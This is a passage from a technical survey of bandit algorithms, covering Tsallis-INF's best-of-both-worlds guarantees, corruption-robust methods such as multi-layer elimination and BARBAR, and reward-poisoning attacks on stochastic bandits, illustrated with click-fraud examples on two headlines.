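Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, dispensed with gap estimates altogether. Their algorithm works with losses. It keeps an estimated total loss Lᵢ for each arm and, in each round, chooses the probabilities wᵢ that maximise

−Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ + (4/η) Σᵢ √wᵢ.

The first term alone would put all the probability on the arm with the lowest estimated loss, which an adversary could exploit. The second term, the regulariser, is largest when the probabilities are equal. Its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so every arm keeps some chance of being chosen. The regulariser comes from Tsallis entropy, a family of measures of how spread out a distribution is. The family has an adjustable power, which is ½ here. The learning rate η balances the two terms.

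Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

wᵢ = 4(η(Lᵢ − x))^−2,

where x is the number, below every Lᵢ, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. INF stands for "implicitly normalized forecaster", because this condition defines x only implicitly. A few steps of Newton's method find it. The whole algorithm is then:

1. In round t, set η = 2/√t and solve for x.
2. Draw an arm from the resulting probabilities.
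3. Observe its loss, divide it by the arm's probability, as Exp3 does, and add the result to that arm's total.

Audibert and Bubeck introduced nearly the same rule in 2009 to remove the factor √(ln K) from Exp3's bound. In *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*, Bubeck calls it a total surprise that the rule also adapts to benign feedback, since it involves no statistical reasoning about random rewards.

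Suppose two arms have mean losses of 0.45 and 0.55, and their estimated totals equal their expected values. With η = 2/√t, the formula becomes wᵢ = t/(Lᵢ − x)². At round 10,000, the totals are 4,500 and 5,500, and x is about 4,399.6. The better arm's probability is 10,000/100.4², or 99.2%, and the worse arm's is 10,000/1,100.4², or 0.8%. The next table gives the worse arm's probability at three different rounds. The last column shows the exponential weights that EXP3++ would use before adding its exploration.

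| Round | Difference in total loss | Tsallis-INF | Ideal rate, 1/(Δ²t) | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 4.5 | 1 in 1 | 1 in 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 121 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,201 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6 trillion |

Exponential weights play the worse arm too often at first and almost never later, so EXP3++ needs separate exploration. Tsallis-INF plays that arm at close to the ideal rate without estimating Δ, the gap between the two arms' expected losses.

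### Why the power is ½

Zimmert and Seldin explain this with a rough calculation for a general power α between 0 and 1. Once the best arm has most of the probability, an inferior arm's probability is roughly proportional to

(η × difference in total loss)^(−1/(1−α)).

Under benign feedback, the difference in total loss is about Δt. With α = ½, the exponent is −2, so a learning rate of order 1/√t gives a probability of order 1/(√t · Δ)² = 1/(Δ²t).

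A learning rate that decays as t^(−α) reaches the same target only if it is proportional to t^(−α)Δ^(1−2α), where Δ is the gap. Unless α = ½, this rate depends on the gap, which the learner doesn't know. At α = 0, for instance, it must be proportional to the gap.

### The self-bounding proof

This calculation replaces noisy estimates with their averages, so it is not a proof. The proof avoids the noise by combining an upper and a lower bound on the regret.

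The lower bound is the self-bounding condition. Write w(i, t) for the average probability of choosing arm i in round t. The condition requires

regret ≥ Σₜ Σᵢ Δᵢ w(i, t) − C.

Under benign feedback this holds exactly with C = 0, because the pseudo-regret is the sum over arms of each arm's gap times its expected number of plays. A positive C allows for corruption.

The upper bound comes from the adversarial analysis, which splits the regret into two terms. Noise in the loss estimates shifts the probabilities, which adds regret proportional to η times the sum of wᵢ^(1−α). The regulariser keeps the probabilities spread out, which adds regret proportional to the increase in 1/η times the sum of wᵢ^α. At α = ½ both sums contain √wᵢ, and with η of order 1/√t both terms are of order √(wᵢ/t) per arm and round.

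Left in that form, the bound would include the best arm. Its probability is close to 1, so its terms alone would add up to order √T. A finer calculation replaces them with terms that depend only on the total probability of all the other arms. In the compact version that Jin and Luo, in *Simultaneously Learning Stochastic and Adversarial Episodic MDPs with Known Transition*, give, the result is

regret ≤ B Σₜ Σ √(w(i, t)/t),

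where B is a constant and the inner sum covers every arm except the best one. This holds on any sequence. Since the square roots of K probabilities add up to at most √K, and the terms 1/√t to at most 2√T, it implies regret of at most 2B√(KT).

For benign feedback, write R for the regret and proceed as follows.

1. Start from R = 2R − R.
2. Replace 2R with twice the upper bound, and subtract the lower bound in place of R. The regret is then at most the sum, over rounds and inferior arms, of 2B√(w/t) − Δw.
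3. Each term contains a single probability w. Whatever its value, the term cannot exceed its maximum, which is B²/(Δt) and occurs at w = B²/(Δ²t).
4. The terms 1/t add up to at most 1 + ln T, so each inferior arm contributes at most B²(1 + ln T)/Δ.

The argument works because the upper bound grows like the square root of w, while the actual regret from playing an inferior arm grows in proportion to w. If the learner played such arms much too often, its regret would exceed the upper bound. The probability that maximises each term has the same form as the ideal rate, 1/(Δ²t). The proof does not require the learner to estimate any gap accurately.

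### The guarantees in numbers

Zimmert and Seldin also analyse a less noisy loss estimate. The learner subtracts ½ from the observed loss before dividing by the probability, then adds ½ to the estimate of every arm, played or not. For an arm with loss 0.6 that the learner plays one time in five, the estimate is 1 or 0.5 instead of 3 or 0, with the same average. Arms with a probability below η² keep the plain estimate. The learning rate η for this version is 4/√t.

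Their Theorem 1 bounds the pseudo-regret of both versions. The sums run over the inferior arms, and Δ_min is the smallest gap.

| Loss estimate | Any sequence | Benign feedback, one best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4√(KT) + 1 | Σ (4 ln T + 12)/Δᵢ + 4 ln T + 1/Δ_min + √K + 8 |
| Reduced-variance | 2√(KT) + 10K ln T + 16 | Σ (ln T + 3)/Δᵢ + 28K ln T + 1/Δ_min + √K + 32 |

For two arms with a gap of 0.1, the bounds compare with those of UCB1 and Exp3 as follows.

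| | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1, benign feedback | 1,107 | 1,476 |
| Tsallis-INF (plain), benign feedback | 747 | 950 |
| Tsallis-INF (reduced-variance), benign feedback | 985 | 1,289 |
| Exp3, any sequence | 1,665 | 16,651 |
| Tsallis-INF (plain), any sequence | 5,658 | 56,570 |
| Tsallis-INF (reduced-variance), any sequence | 3,121 | 28,669 |

So adversarial protection no longer makes the benign guarantee worse than UCB1's. In the easy problem with a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, where SAO would still be exploring, the plain version's bound is about 201, compared with 223 for UCB1. Exp3 has the better adversarial bound when there are only two arms, but its bound includes an extra factor of √(ln K), which grows with the number of arms, K.

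The reduced-variance version has the higher bound under benign feedback here only because of the term 28K ln T. Over a million rounds, its bound is lower than the other version's when the gap is below about 0.07. As gaps shrink, its leading term is within a factor of 2 of the best any algorithm can achieve on benign feedback, and its adversarial bound is within a factor of 15 of the corresponding limit. Auer and Chiang's lower bound applies to both versions because their benign regret is of order log T.

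### Fixed gaps with moving averages

The proof uses the gaps but not the mean losses, so the logarithmic bound extends beyond benign feedback to the stochastically constrained adversary, a setting Wei and Luo introduced in 2018. This adversary can change every arm's mean loss from round to round, even in response to the learner's past choices, as long as the differences between arms stay the same. For example, all headlines may get fewer clicks at weekends while headline A keeps a lead of ten percentage points. The best arm stays the same, and the self-bounding condition holds with C = 0.

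Zimmert and Seldin found in simulations that algorithms designed for benign feedback can fail badly here. They compared Tsallis-INF with UCB1, Exp3, EXP3++, the earlier algorithm Broad, and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, draws one value from each, and plays the arm with the best draw. Each experiment ran for up to 10 million rounds, with 100 repetitions.

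On ordinary benign feedback, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, followed closely by the reduced-variance version of Tsallis-INF and then by the plain version. UCB1, Exp3 and EXP3++ performed about equally well. Broad's constants were too large for practical use.

In the second experiment, the best arm's mean loss alternated between 1 − Δ and 0, while the other arms' alternated between 1 and Δ. Each phase was 1.6 times as long as the one before. UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, whereas Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic. The shifts also had little effect on Exp3, EXP3++ and Broad. Zimmert and Seldin believe this was the first demonstration that Thompson sampling is vulnerable in adversarial environments.

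The likely cause is that UCB1 compares averages taken over different rounds. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and UCB1 has settled on a worse arm, which it plays through both kinds of phase. That arm's average loss then swings between about 0.45 and 0.65. UCB1 is most likely to try the best arm again during high-loss phases, when this average rises. But the best arm's loss in those phases is 0.9, so it looks worse than the arm UCB1 is already playing. Because the phases keep getting longer, the average keeps swinging and the mistake can persist.

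Importance weighting avoids this problem because its estimates are unbiased for every arm in every round. A change that affects all arms equally cancels out, and the expected difference keeps growing by Δ per round.

### When several arms tie for best

Theorem 1's logarithmic bound assumes a single best arm because Zimmert and Seldin could remove only one arm from the sum in the upper bound. If two arms tie, the second stays in the sum with a gap of zero, so no negative term −Δw offsets it. They suspected the assumption was a weakness of the proof. To check, they simulated one arm with mean loss 9/16 and a growing number of arms with mean loss 7/16. Regret fell as they added copies of the best arm.

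Ito (2021), in *Parameter-Free Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms with Hybrid Data-Dependent Regret Bounds*, proved them right by showing that the same algorithm has logarithmic regret under benign feedback even when several arms are tied for best.

Jin, Liu and Luo (2023), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits*, removed the assumption for a broad family of regularisers. They also found a way to use powers other than ½ without knowing the gaps. Each arm gets its own learning rate, which depends on how often the algorithm has chosen that arm so far. At α = ½ the dependence vanishes and the usual 1/√t schedule returns. With U the number of arms tied for best, their bounds depend on

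G = U/Δ_min + Σ 1/Δᵢ.

| Regulariser | Benign feedback | Any sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tsallis entropy, power ½ | G log T | √(KT) |
| Log-barrier (the limit α = 0) | G log T | √(KT log T) |
| Shannon entropy (the limit α = 1, as in Exp3) | G log² T | √(KT) · log T |

The term U/Δ_min makes these bounds worse as more arms tie for best. With 50 such arms and one inferior arm at a gap of 0.1, G is 510, while the usual sum of 1/Δᵢ is 10. Ito's bound for Tsallis-INF, which has the usual sum plus a term of order K, fits the simulations better.

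Algorithms can also adapt without a regulariser. In *Revisiting Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Unbounded Perturbations in Bandit Problems*, Lee and Ito (2025) obtained guarantees for both benign and adversarial feedback by adding random noise to the arms' scores and playing the arm with the best noisy score. Symmetric noise works for two arms, but with more arms it can violate a condition that the standard proof needs.

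### Linear bandits and Markov decision processes

In a linear bandit, a list of d numbers describes each action, and the expected loss is a linear function of those numbers. Trying one action therefore gives information about others, which helps when there are too many actions to try separately. Extending the self-bounding proof to such problems usually required a new regulariser and learning rate for each one.

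Dann, Wei and Zimmert (2023), in *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond*, found a general conversion instead. It takes an algorithm with only an adversarial guarantee and adds a benign one:

1. Pick one action at random as the candidate.
2. In each round, either play the candidate or let the original algorithm choose among all the other actions. A small two-option bandit algorithm, with a regulariser like that of Tsallis-INF, makes this choice.
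3. Count how often each action comes up. If another action accounts for at least half the plays since the last restart, and this period is at least twice as long as the previous one, make that action the new candidate and restart.

The self-bounding upper bound then has to hold only when the candidate is the best action. For every other action, the ordinary adversarial bound is enough. The original algorithm must also work when it receives feedback in only some rounds, and its regret must rise gradually as feedback becomes rarer. Many standard algorithms can meet this requirement.

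For linear bandits with N actions, the conversion gives regret of order √(dT log N) on any sequence and d log N · log T / Δ under benign feedback. Dann and colleagues describe this as the first linear-bandit result to combine log T regret under benign feedback with a near-optimal adversarial guarantee. They also cover contextual bandits, where the best action depends on information the learner sees before choosing.

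A Markov decision process adds states, and each action affects which state comes next, so a poor choice can have delayed consequences. In 2020, Jin and Luo gave the first algorithm for this setting with guarantees in both regimes, assuming the learner knows the probabilities of moving between states. Within each state, they apply the square-root regulariser to the probability of each action and to the remaining probability of that state. The second term is necessary because the proof must exclude the best action in every state, and a direct copy of Tsallis-INF's regulariser would let it exclude only one state's best action in each step of an episode.

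By 2026 the self-bounding condition had become a standard assumption. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses it for processes whose losses can occasionally be extreme. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) combines Shannon and Tsallis entropy for a network of learners that share information, and obtains regret of order log² T when feedback is benign.

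Until late 2026, detect-and-switch algorithms still had one advantage in linear bandits. Some actions add little regret but reveal a lot about the others, and a learner that uses them can have regret far below log T / Δ. The best possible rate is c* log T, where c* is the lowest regret needed to gather enough information to identify the best action. A detect-and-switch algorithm came within logarithmic factors of this rate in 2021, while the single-rule algorithms did not. Zhao and Tan closed most of the difference in November 2026. Their algorithm has benign regret of order c* log N · log T, plus a term that doesn't grow with T, and adversarial regret of order √(dT log N).

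### No alarm

None of these algorithms reports that the feedback has changed. In the earlier example of two arms with a gap of 0.1, the arms might swap mean losses after 10,000 rounds. If we ignore noise, Tsallis-INF responds as follows.

| Round | Difference in estimated total loss | Probability of the arm that was worse at first |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 15,000 | 500 | 3.8% |
| 19,000 | 100 | 28% |
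| 20,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 25,000 | −500 | 94% |

The probability rises smoothly, passing one half when the two totals are equal, and the algorithm never registers a change. A user could not infer the change from the probabilities either, because they depend only on the round number and the estimated totals. A benign problem with a gap of 0.0053 would also produce a difference of 100 at round 19,000, and the algorithm would then have exactly the same probabilities even though nothing had changed.

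Some newer algorithms monitor their own runs, but for purposes other than detecting a switch to adversarial feedback. The restarts in Dann and colleagues' method depend on how often each action is chosen, and they can occur under benign feedback whenever the first candidate is poor.

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses two explicit tests in DUET, an algorithm for improving on an existing policy, such as a recommendation system already in use, without losing much. DUET mixes the existing policy with a learning algorithm and compares both with the best fixed action according to the estimated losses. If the learning algorithm has fallen too far behind that action, DUET doubles the amount of regret it will tolerate and restarts with a smaller share for the learning algorithm. If the existing policy has fallen far enough behind, DUET doubles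 the learning algorithm's share. Expected regret against the existing policy grows only like log T, even under adversarial feedback. Both tests measure performance, so either can be triggered whether or not the rewards have been manipulated.

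## Feedback that is only partly corrupted

When a competitor pays for fake clicks, most of the website's clicks are usually still honest. A best-of-both-worlds guarantee covers this case poorly because it gives regret of order log T only if every reward is benign, so a single fake click formally weakens the guarantee to regret near √T.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) asked in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* how fast regret has to rise as manipulation increases. In one of their examples, a bot makes a rival's ad look unpopular by running searches that bring up the ad and never clicking on it.

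### The corruption budget

Their model has the same protocol as Gupta and colleagues' later paper: an adversary sees the true rewards and can change them to any values between 0 and 1 before the learner draws an arm. The adversary also knows the learner's current probabilities and all its past choices. The corruption budget C limits the total change:

Σₜ maxᵢ |reported reward of arm i − true reward of arm i| ≤ C.

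Only the largest change in a round counts, so each round adds at most 1 to C. If an adversary erases a click on headline A and adds one to headline B in the same round, C increases by 1, whichever headline the website shows. The feedback is benign when C = 0, and the adversary can set every reward when C = T.

The adversary must choose the corruption before the learner draws its arm, and the remedies below depend on this restriction. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* instead lets the corruption depend on the chosen arm.

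### How a short attack defeats elimination

Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, an algorithm closely related to UCB1. The learner plays all arms in turn and keeps an interval around each arm's average reward. After n plays of an arm, its interval extends √(ln(2KT/δ)/n) to either side of the average, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. When one arm's whole interval lies below another's, the learner permanently discards the lower arm.

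In the earlier example, headlines A and B have click rates of 50% and 40%, and the learner plays a million rounds with δ = 1%. If the feedback is uncorrupted, the intervals separate after about 7,900 plays of each headline. The learner then discards B, having lost about 790 clicks.

Now suppose an adversary controls the first 160 rounds and reports no clicks on A and a click every time on B. After 80 plays each, the averages are 0 and 1 and the intervals no longer overlap, so the learner discards A. All later feedback is uncorrupted, but the learner never plays A again and so gets no data that would correct the mistake. It loses about 100,000 clicks by the end, even though the adversary controlled only 0.016% of the rounds. The attack needs about 8 ln(2KT/δ) rounds here, so its length grows only like log T.

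### Wider intervals and a slow copy

If the learner knows C, it can add C/n to the width of each interval. A total change of C can move an average over n plays by at most C/n, so the arm's true mean stays inside the wider interval and the best arm survives with high probability. The wider intervals slow elimination. For C = 200, the learner needs about 15,000 plays of each headline before it can discard B, instead of 7,900. For C = 10,000, it needs about 244,000 and loses about 24,000 clicks even if nobody attacks.

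To avoid paying for attacks that never happen, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the elimination algorithm:

- The fast copy has ordinary intervals and makes the choice in most rounds.
- The slow copy makes the choice with probability 1/C. Its intervals are slightly wider, by an amount that depends on log T and not on C.

Each copy learns only from the rounds in which it makes the choice. The adversary cannot predict which copy will choose, so on average only C · (1/C) = 1 unit of corruption reaches the slow copy. With probability 1 − δ, the amount is at most ln(1/δ) + 3, which is about 7.6 for δ = 1%. The slightly wider intervals are enough to account for this much corruption.

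When the slow copy discards an arm, the fast copy discards it too. This matters most when an attack has made the fast copy wrongly discard A. Once the slow copy discards B, the fast copy has no arms left, so the learner plays A, which is still active in the slow copy.

Under benign feedback, each inferior arm contributes regret of the usual order, log T / Δ. Under attack, the learner may play an inferior arm until the slow copy discards it, which takes about log T / Δ² plays of that arm by the slow copy. The slow copy acts once in C rounds and divides its plays among up to K arms, so each inferior arm can contribute regret of order KC log² T / Δ. The second logarithm makes the bound hold with high probability.

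For the two headlines and C = 200, the slow copy needs about 10,000 plays of each headline, which takes about four million rounds. If the attack has misled the fast copy, the learner loses up to 400,000 clicks in that time. The wide-interval version loses about 1,500 clicks on benign feedback and not much more under attack. So the second copy reduces the loss on benign feedback, but recovery from an attack is very slow.

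### Layers for an unknown budget

A learner that doesn't know C can run about log₂ T copies, or layers, at once, which is about 20 for a million rounds. Layer ℓ makes the choice with probability 2^−ℓ, and layer 1 also takes the small probability left over. An attack with a budget of 200 puts about 100 units of corruption into layer 1, but on average less than one unit into layer 8, which acts about once in 256 rounds.

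When a layer discards an arm, all faster layers discard it too. If the learner draws a layer with no arms left, it uses the fastest layer that still has some. The faster layers give an early answer that may be wrong, and slower layers later confirm or overturn it. The learner does not need to identify which layer was slow enough.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

Σ (KC log(KT/δ) + log T) · log(KT/δ) / Δᵢ,

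where the sum covers the inferior arms. Lykouris and colleagues also show that each arm's term need only count the corruption of that arm and of the best arm, so fake clicks on a third headline add nothing to it.

The method also works with other kinds of feedback. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ranked lists, where a user reads from the top and clicks the first attractive item. The algorithm keeps a separate set of discarded items for each position in the list, and its regret also grows linearly with C.

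### BARBAR

The budget in this bound is multiplied by 1/Δ, so corruption does most damage when the arms are hard to tell apart. Gupta and colleagues removed that factor with BARBAR (Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse), which never discards an arm. It works in epochs:

1. Before the first epoch, set every arm's estimated gap to 1.
2. At the start of an epoch, plan λ/g² plays for each arm, where g is its estimated gap from the previous epoch and λ is a constant of about 1,024 ln(8K log₂ T/δ). The epoch's length is the sum of these numbers.
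3. In each round of the epoch, draw an arm at random, in proportion to its planned plays.
4. At the end, compute each arm's average reward from this epoch alone. The new estimated gap is the difference between a cautious estimate of the best average and the arm's own average, but never less than 2^−m after epoch m.

The lower limit halves after every epoch, so an arm that keeps looking best gets four times as many planned plays in each epoch as in the one before, and the epochs grow accordingly. An arm that looks bad still gets λ/g² plays in every epoch, which is the "recourse" in the name.

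The random draw in step 3 spreads the corruption evenly. If the adversary corrupts the feedback by a total of c in an epoch of N rounds, it can shift any arm's average by at most about 2c/N beyond ordinary noise. This holds even for an arm the learner seldom plays, because the adversary doesn't know when the learner will play it.

Damage from an attack also fades. In the analysis, the effect of one epoch's corruption on later gap estimates shrinks by a factor of 8 with each further epoch, while the number of plays that a bad arm can get grows by a factor of 4. The extra regret therefore halves from one epoch to the next, and the total stays proportional to the amount of corruption. Adding this up over the arms gives regret of order

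KC + Σ log² T / Δᵢ.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the improvement with gaps of √(K/T), the hardest benign case. With 100 arms and a million rounds, for example, the gaps are 0.01, and regret of order √(KT) = 10,000 is unavoidable even without an attack. Up to constants and logarithms, BARBAR's extra term KC reaches 10,000 only at C = 100, while the multi-layer bound at C = 1 is already a million, the most any learner can lose in a million rounds.

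Another of their examples shows that BARBAR can actually incur the factor K in its regret bound. One arm always gives reward 1 and the others give 0. The adversary uses its budget C to make the good arm return 0 throughout a single epoch. All the arms then look equally good, so in the next epoch the algorithm plays each of them about C times, and the K − 1 bad arms add about (K − 1)C to the regret.

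Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, removed this factor with a variant called BARBAT. They traced the problem to the epoch lengths, which depend on the reported rewards, so an adversary can lengthen the next epoch by corrupting the current one. BARBAT fixes the lengths in advance and gives all the spare plays to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. Its regret is of order C + Σ log² T / Δᵢ, plus a term that doesn't grow with T. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) describes SAMBA, whose regret bound, of order log T + C, has one fewer factor of log T. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), a bound in which C is added rather than multiplied has become the standard benchmark.

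These results describe orders of growth, and BARBAR's constants are large. For the two headlines with δ = 1%, λ is about 10,600. The lower limit on the estimated gap stays above the true gap of 0.1 for the first three epochs, so the algorithm plays both headlines equally often until the fourth epoch ends, at about round 1.8 million. In a run of a million rounds, it would lose 50,000 clicks, as many as it would by choosing headlines at random.

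### Lower bounds in C

When regret is measured on true rewards, no algorithm can avoid regret of order C. In Gupta and colleagues' proof, one arm always pays 1 and the other 0, and in each of the first 2C rounds the adversary tosses a fair coin to decide whether to swap the two rewards. The expected total corruption is therefore C. The reported rewards in these rounds contain no information about which arm is better, so the learner can only guess. Each wrong guess loses a full unit of true reward, which adds up to about C. Neither knowing C in advance nor accepting higher regret under benign feedback avoids this loss.

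No such unconditional lower bound holds for regret measured on reported rewards, because Exp3 keeps that regret near √T for every C. Lykouris and colleagues adapted Auer and Chiang's argument to prove a conditional one. In their proof, the adversary makes the truly better arm look worse for the first C rounds and then stops, and with constant probability the learner fails to notice the change before round 3C.

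Suppose a learner's pseudo-regret is at most of order log T / Δ on every benign problem with two arms. Then for any exponents 0 < ε < ε′ < 1, there is a budget C between T^ε and T^ε′, and an attack within that budget, for which the learner's regret is of order C with constant probability. A weaker version holds when the benign regret is of order (log T)^β with β below 2, the same threshold as in Auer and Chiang's theorem.

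### Tsallis-INF under corruption

Tsallis-INF tolerates corruption without modification. Zimmert and Seldin showed that feedback corrupted by an adversary with budget C satisfies the self-bounding condition with constant 2C. The adversary can make the learner's losses look smaller by at most C in total and the best arm's losses look larger by at most C. The regret on the reported losses is therefore at most 2C below the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap times the number of times it is played.

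The proof uses this condition with a weight λ between 0 and 1. For two arms, the bound is of order log T / (λΔ) + λC. A smaller λ reduces the second term and increases the first. When C is large, the best λ makes the two terms equal, so the bound becomes of order √(C log T / Δ). The algorithm doesn't use λ and doesn't need C or Δ as inputs.

The reduced-variance version of Tsallis-INF has a worst-case regret bound of about 3,120 over a million rounds. Under corruption, the bound is about 985 + 2C when the amount of corruption, C, is below about 89, and about 37.75√C + 807 when C is larger.

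| Corruption budget C | Share of rounds, if each costs 1 | Bound on regret on reported rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 985 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1,185 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,001 |
| 3,760 | 0.376% | 3,120 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3,120 (the corruption formula gives 4,582) |

For this problem, the corruption bound is better than the bound for arbitrary sequences only if C is below 3,760, which means the adversary controls less than 0.4% of the rounds. Actual regret may be well below either bound.

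A sharper analysis raises this limit a little. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, derived both bounds from one optimisation problem, so the corruption bound gradually becomes one of order √(KT) as C grows. They roughly replace log T with log(T/C), which matters most when C is a substantial fraction of T. With their constants, the worst-case bound for the two headlines is about 2,900, and the corruption bound stays below it until C is about 4,850.

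The √C dependence is close to the best possible. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) proves a lower bound of order K/Δ + √(CK/Δ), using an adversary who spends the budget on shrinking the gaps. A budget of C can hide a gap of Δ for about C/Δ rounds. The arms are nearly indistinguishable during those rounds, so regret of order √(CK/Δ) is unavoidable. Tsallis-INF's bound is higher only by logarithmic factors.

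A bound that grows like √C is compatible with the lower bounds of order C because they apply to different kinds of regret. Tsallis-INF's guarantee is for pseudo-regret on reported rewards. Lykouris and colleagues' lower bound also uses reported rewards, but it concerns the regret of individual runs, which a bound on pseudo-regret doesn't limit. Gupta and colleagues' lower bound uses true rewards. Ito points out that regret on the two kinds of reward can differ by up to 2C, so on true rewards Tsallis-INF's guarantee also includes a term of order C. At C = 3,760 the difference could be 7,520, more than twice the bound on reported rewards.

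The next table lists the guarantees with constants left out. S stands for the sum of 1/Δᵢ over the inferior arms.

| Algorithm | Upper bound | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer elimination | (KC log T + log T) · log T · S | Regret on reported rewards, with high probability |
| BARBAR | KC + log² T · S | Expected pseudo-regret on true rewards |
| BARBAT | C + log² T · S, plus a term that doesn't grow with T | Expected pseudo-regret on true rewards |
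| Tsallis-INF | log T · S + √(C log T · S) | Pseudo-regret on reported rewards |

According to Hu and Chen, Tsallis-INF's bound is of order C + log T · S when converted to true rewards, which is better than BARBAT's by a logarithm. They still argue for BARBAT because it doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem in every round and extends more easily to learners that update only in batches or work in groups.

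Tsallis-INF also has a worst-case guarantee, which the two elimination methods and BARBAR lack because their bounds grow with C until they become vacuous. Lykouris and colleagues sketch a partial remedy that replaces the slowest layers with SAPO. The user picks a power a below ½. The pseudo-regret then has the multi-layer bound for budgets up to T^a and is of order T^(a+1/2), up to logarithms, for larger ones. With a million rounds and a = ¼, the multi-layer bound holds for budgets up to about 32, and beyond that the pseudo-regret is of order 32,000, up to logarithms.

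### A temporary attack

Suppose the two headlines get honest feedback for 1,000 rounds. For the next 700 rounds, a competitor erases every click on A and reports a click every time the site shows B. After that the feedback is honest again until round 1,000,000.

Simple elimination has not discarded anything by round 1,000. About 600 rounds into the attack, it discards A and then plays B for the rest of the run, losing close to 100,000 real clicks.

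Restarting would let the learner recover here. Gupta and colleagues show that when all the corruption comes at the beginning, restarting elimination from scratch each time the round number doubles is enough. The restart at round 2,048 erases the effect of the attack, and the total loss is about 5,600 clicks, mostly from exploring again after every restart. However, the method does not protect against a later attack. If the competitor waits for the restart at round 524,288 and corrupts the next 160 rounds, the learner discards A, plays B until the end, and loses about 48,000 clicks.

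Tsallis-INF goes over to B during the attack and later returns to A. Ignoring noise, its probabilities change as follows.

| Round | B's estimated total loss minus A's | Probability of showing A |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (attack begins) | 100 | 94% |
| 1,700 (attack ends) | −600 | 0.4% |
| 7,700 | 0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 230 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 9,230 | 99.9% |

The attack moves the difference by 1 in every round, while honest feedback moves it back by only 0.1, so 700 rounds of fraud take another 6,000 rounds to undo. The learner loses roughly 700 real clicks over the whole run. In practice the recovery time would vary a lot, because at the lowest point the learner shows A only about once in 240 rounds and its estimates for A are very noisy.

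SAO and BARBAR would still be dividing their plays about equally after a million rounds. To see how they respond to an attack, we need a much longer run in which the attack begins after both have settled on A and lasts long enough to affect their averages.

The attack makes one of SAO's two conditions fail, so SAO switches to Exp3.P. It stays with Exp3.P when the feedback becomes honest again, because it has no test for returning to its fast mode. SAO still finds A, so this does much less harm than discarding the best arm. But its guarantee is now of order √T for all the remaining rounds, so after one temporary attack SAO can lose the advantage it was designed to have under benign feedback, however long the honest period that follows.

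BARBAR recovers from an attack without switching modes. If the attack fills one epoch and makes B look better than A, BARBAR plays B more often in the next epoch, which is about four times as long. It still plays A a limited number of times in that epoch, and since the feedback is no longer corrupted, those plays show that A is better. In the epoch after that, it plays A more often again. Multi-layer elimination also recovers, even if its fast layers have discarded A, because a slower layer eventually discards B.

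### An attack that never ends

In a milder version, the fraud continues to the last round, with fake clicks that hold B's recorded rate at 60% from round 1,001 onwards. Each round uses 0.2 units of the budget on average, so C is about 200,000 over a million rounds. Tsallis-INF starts to favour B at about round 2,000 and stays with it. SAO and BARBAR would do the same in a long enough run.

Regret on reported rewards stays low, at most about 3,120 for Tsallis-INF, while the learner loses nearly 100,000 real clicks. None of the guarantees rules this out. BARBAR's term KC is 400,000 here before constants, four times the maximum loss from always showing B.

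Simple elimination could do better than all of them by accident. If the fraud began after round 16,000, the algorithm would already have discarded B, so it would keep showing A regardless of B's recorded clicks and lose only about 790 real clicks. But it would also keep showing A if readers had genuinely come to prefer B, and would then lose 0.1 real clicks per round. The recorded clicks can be identical in both cases.

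## Regret on reported rewards and regret on true rewards

The endless fraud in the last example used about 200,000 units of corruption budget. A competitor who can see each choice before tampering with its reward can do the same damage with far less, because of the algorithm's own guarantee. A learner with low regret on reported rewards must end up playing an arm whose reported total is close to the highest, so the competitor can make a bad arm look clearly best and rely on the learner to play it.

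### The argument for benign feedback

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) places an attacker between the environment and the learner. In each round, the learner plays an arm. The attacker sees the arm and its reward, and may change the reward before passing it on. The attacker wants the learner to play one inferior arm, the target, almost all the time. The attack cost is the total size of the changes.

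1. The learner has regret of order log T on every benign problem.
2. The attacker's changes put the reported mean of every other arm below the target's mean by at least a fixed amount.
3. The learner sees only the rewards it receives. They look like draws from a benign problem in which the target is the best arm, so the guarantee in step 1 applies to that problem.
4. In that problem, every play of another arm adds at least a fixed amount to the regret. The learner can therefore play the other arms only about log T times.
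5. The attacker changes rewards only in those rounds, so the attack cost is of order log T too.

Step 5 requires that the attacker does not change the target's rewards. An attacker who raised them instead would have to change the reward in nearly every round, because a successful attack makes the learner nearly always play the target.

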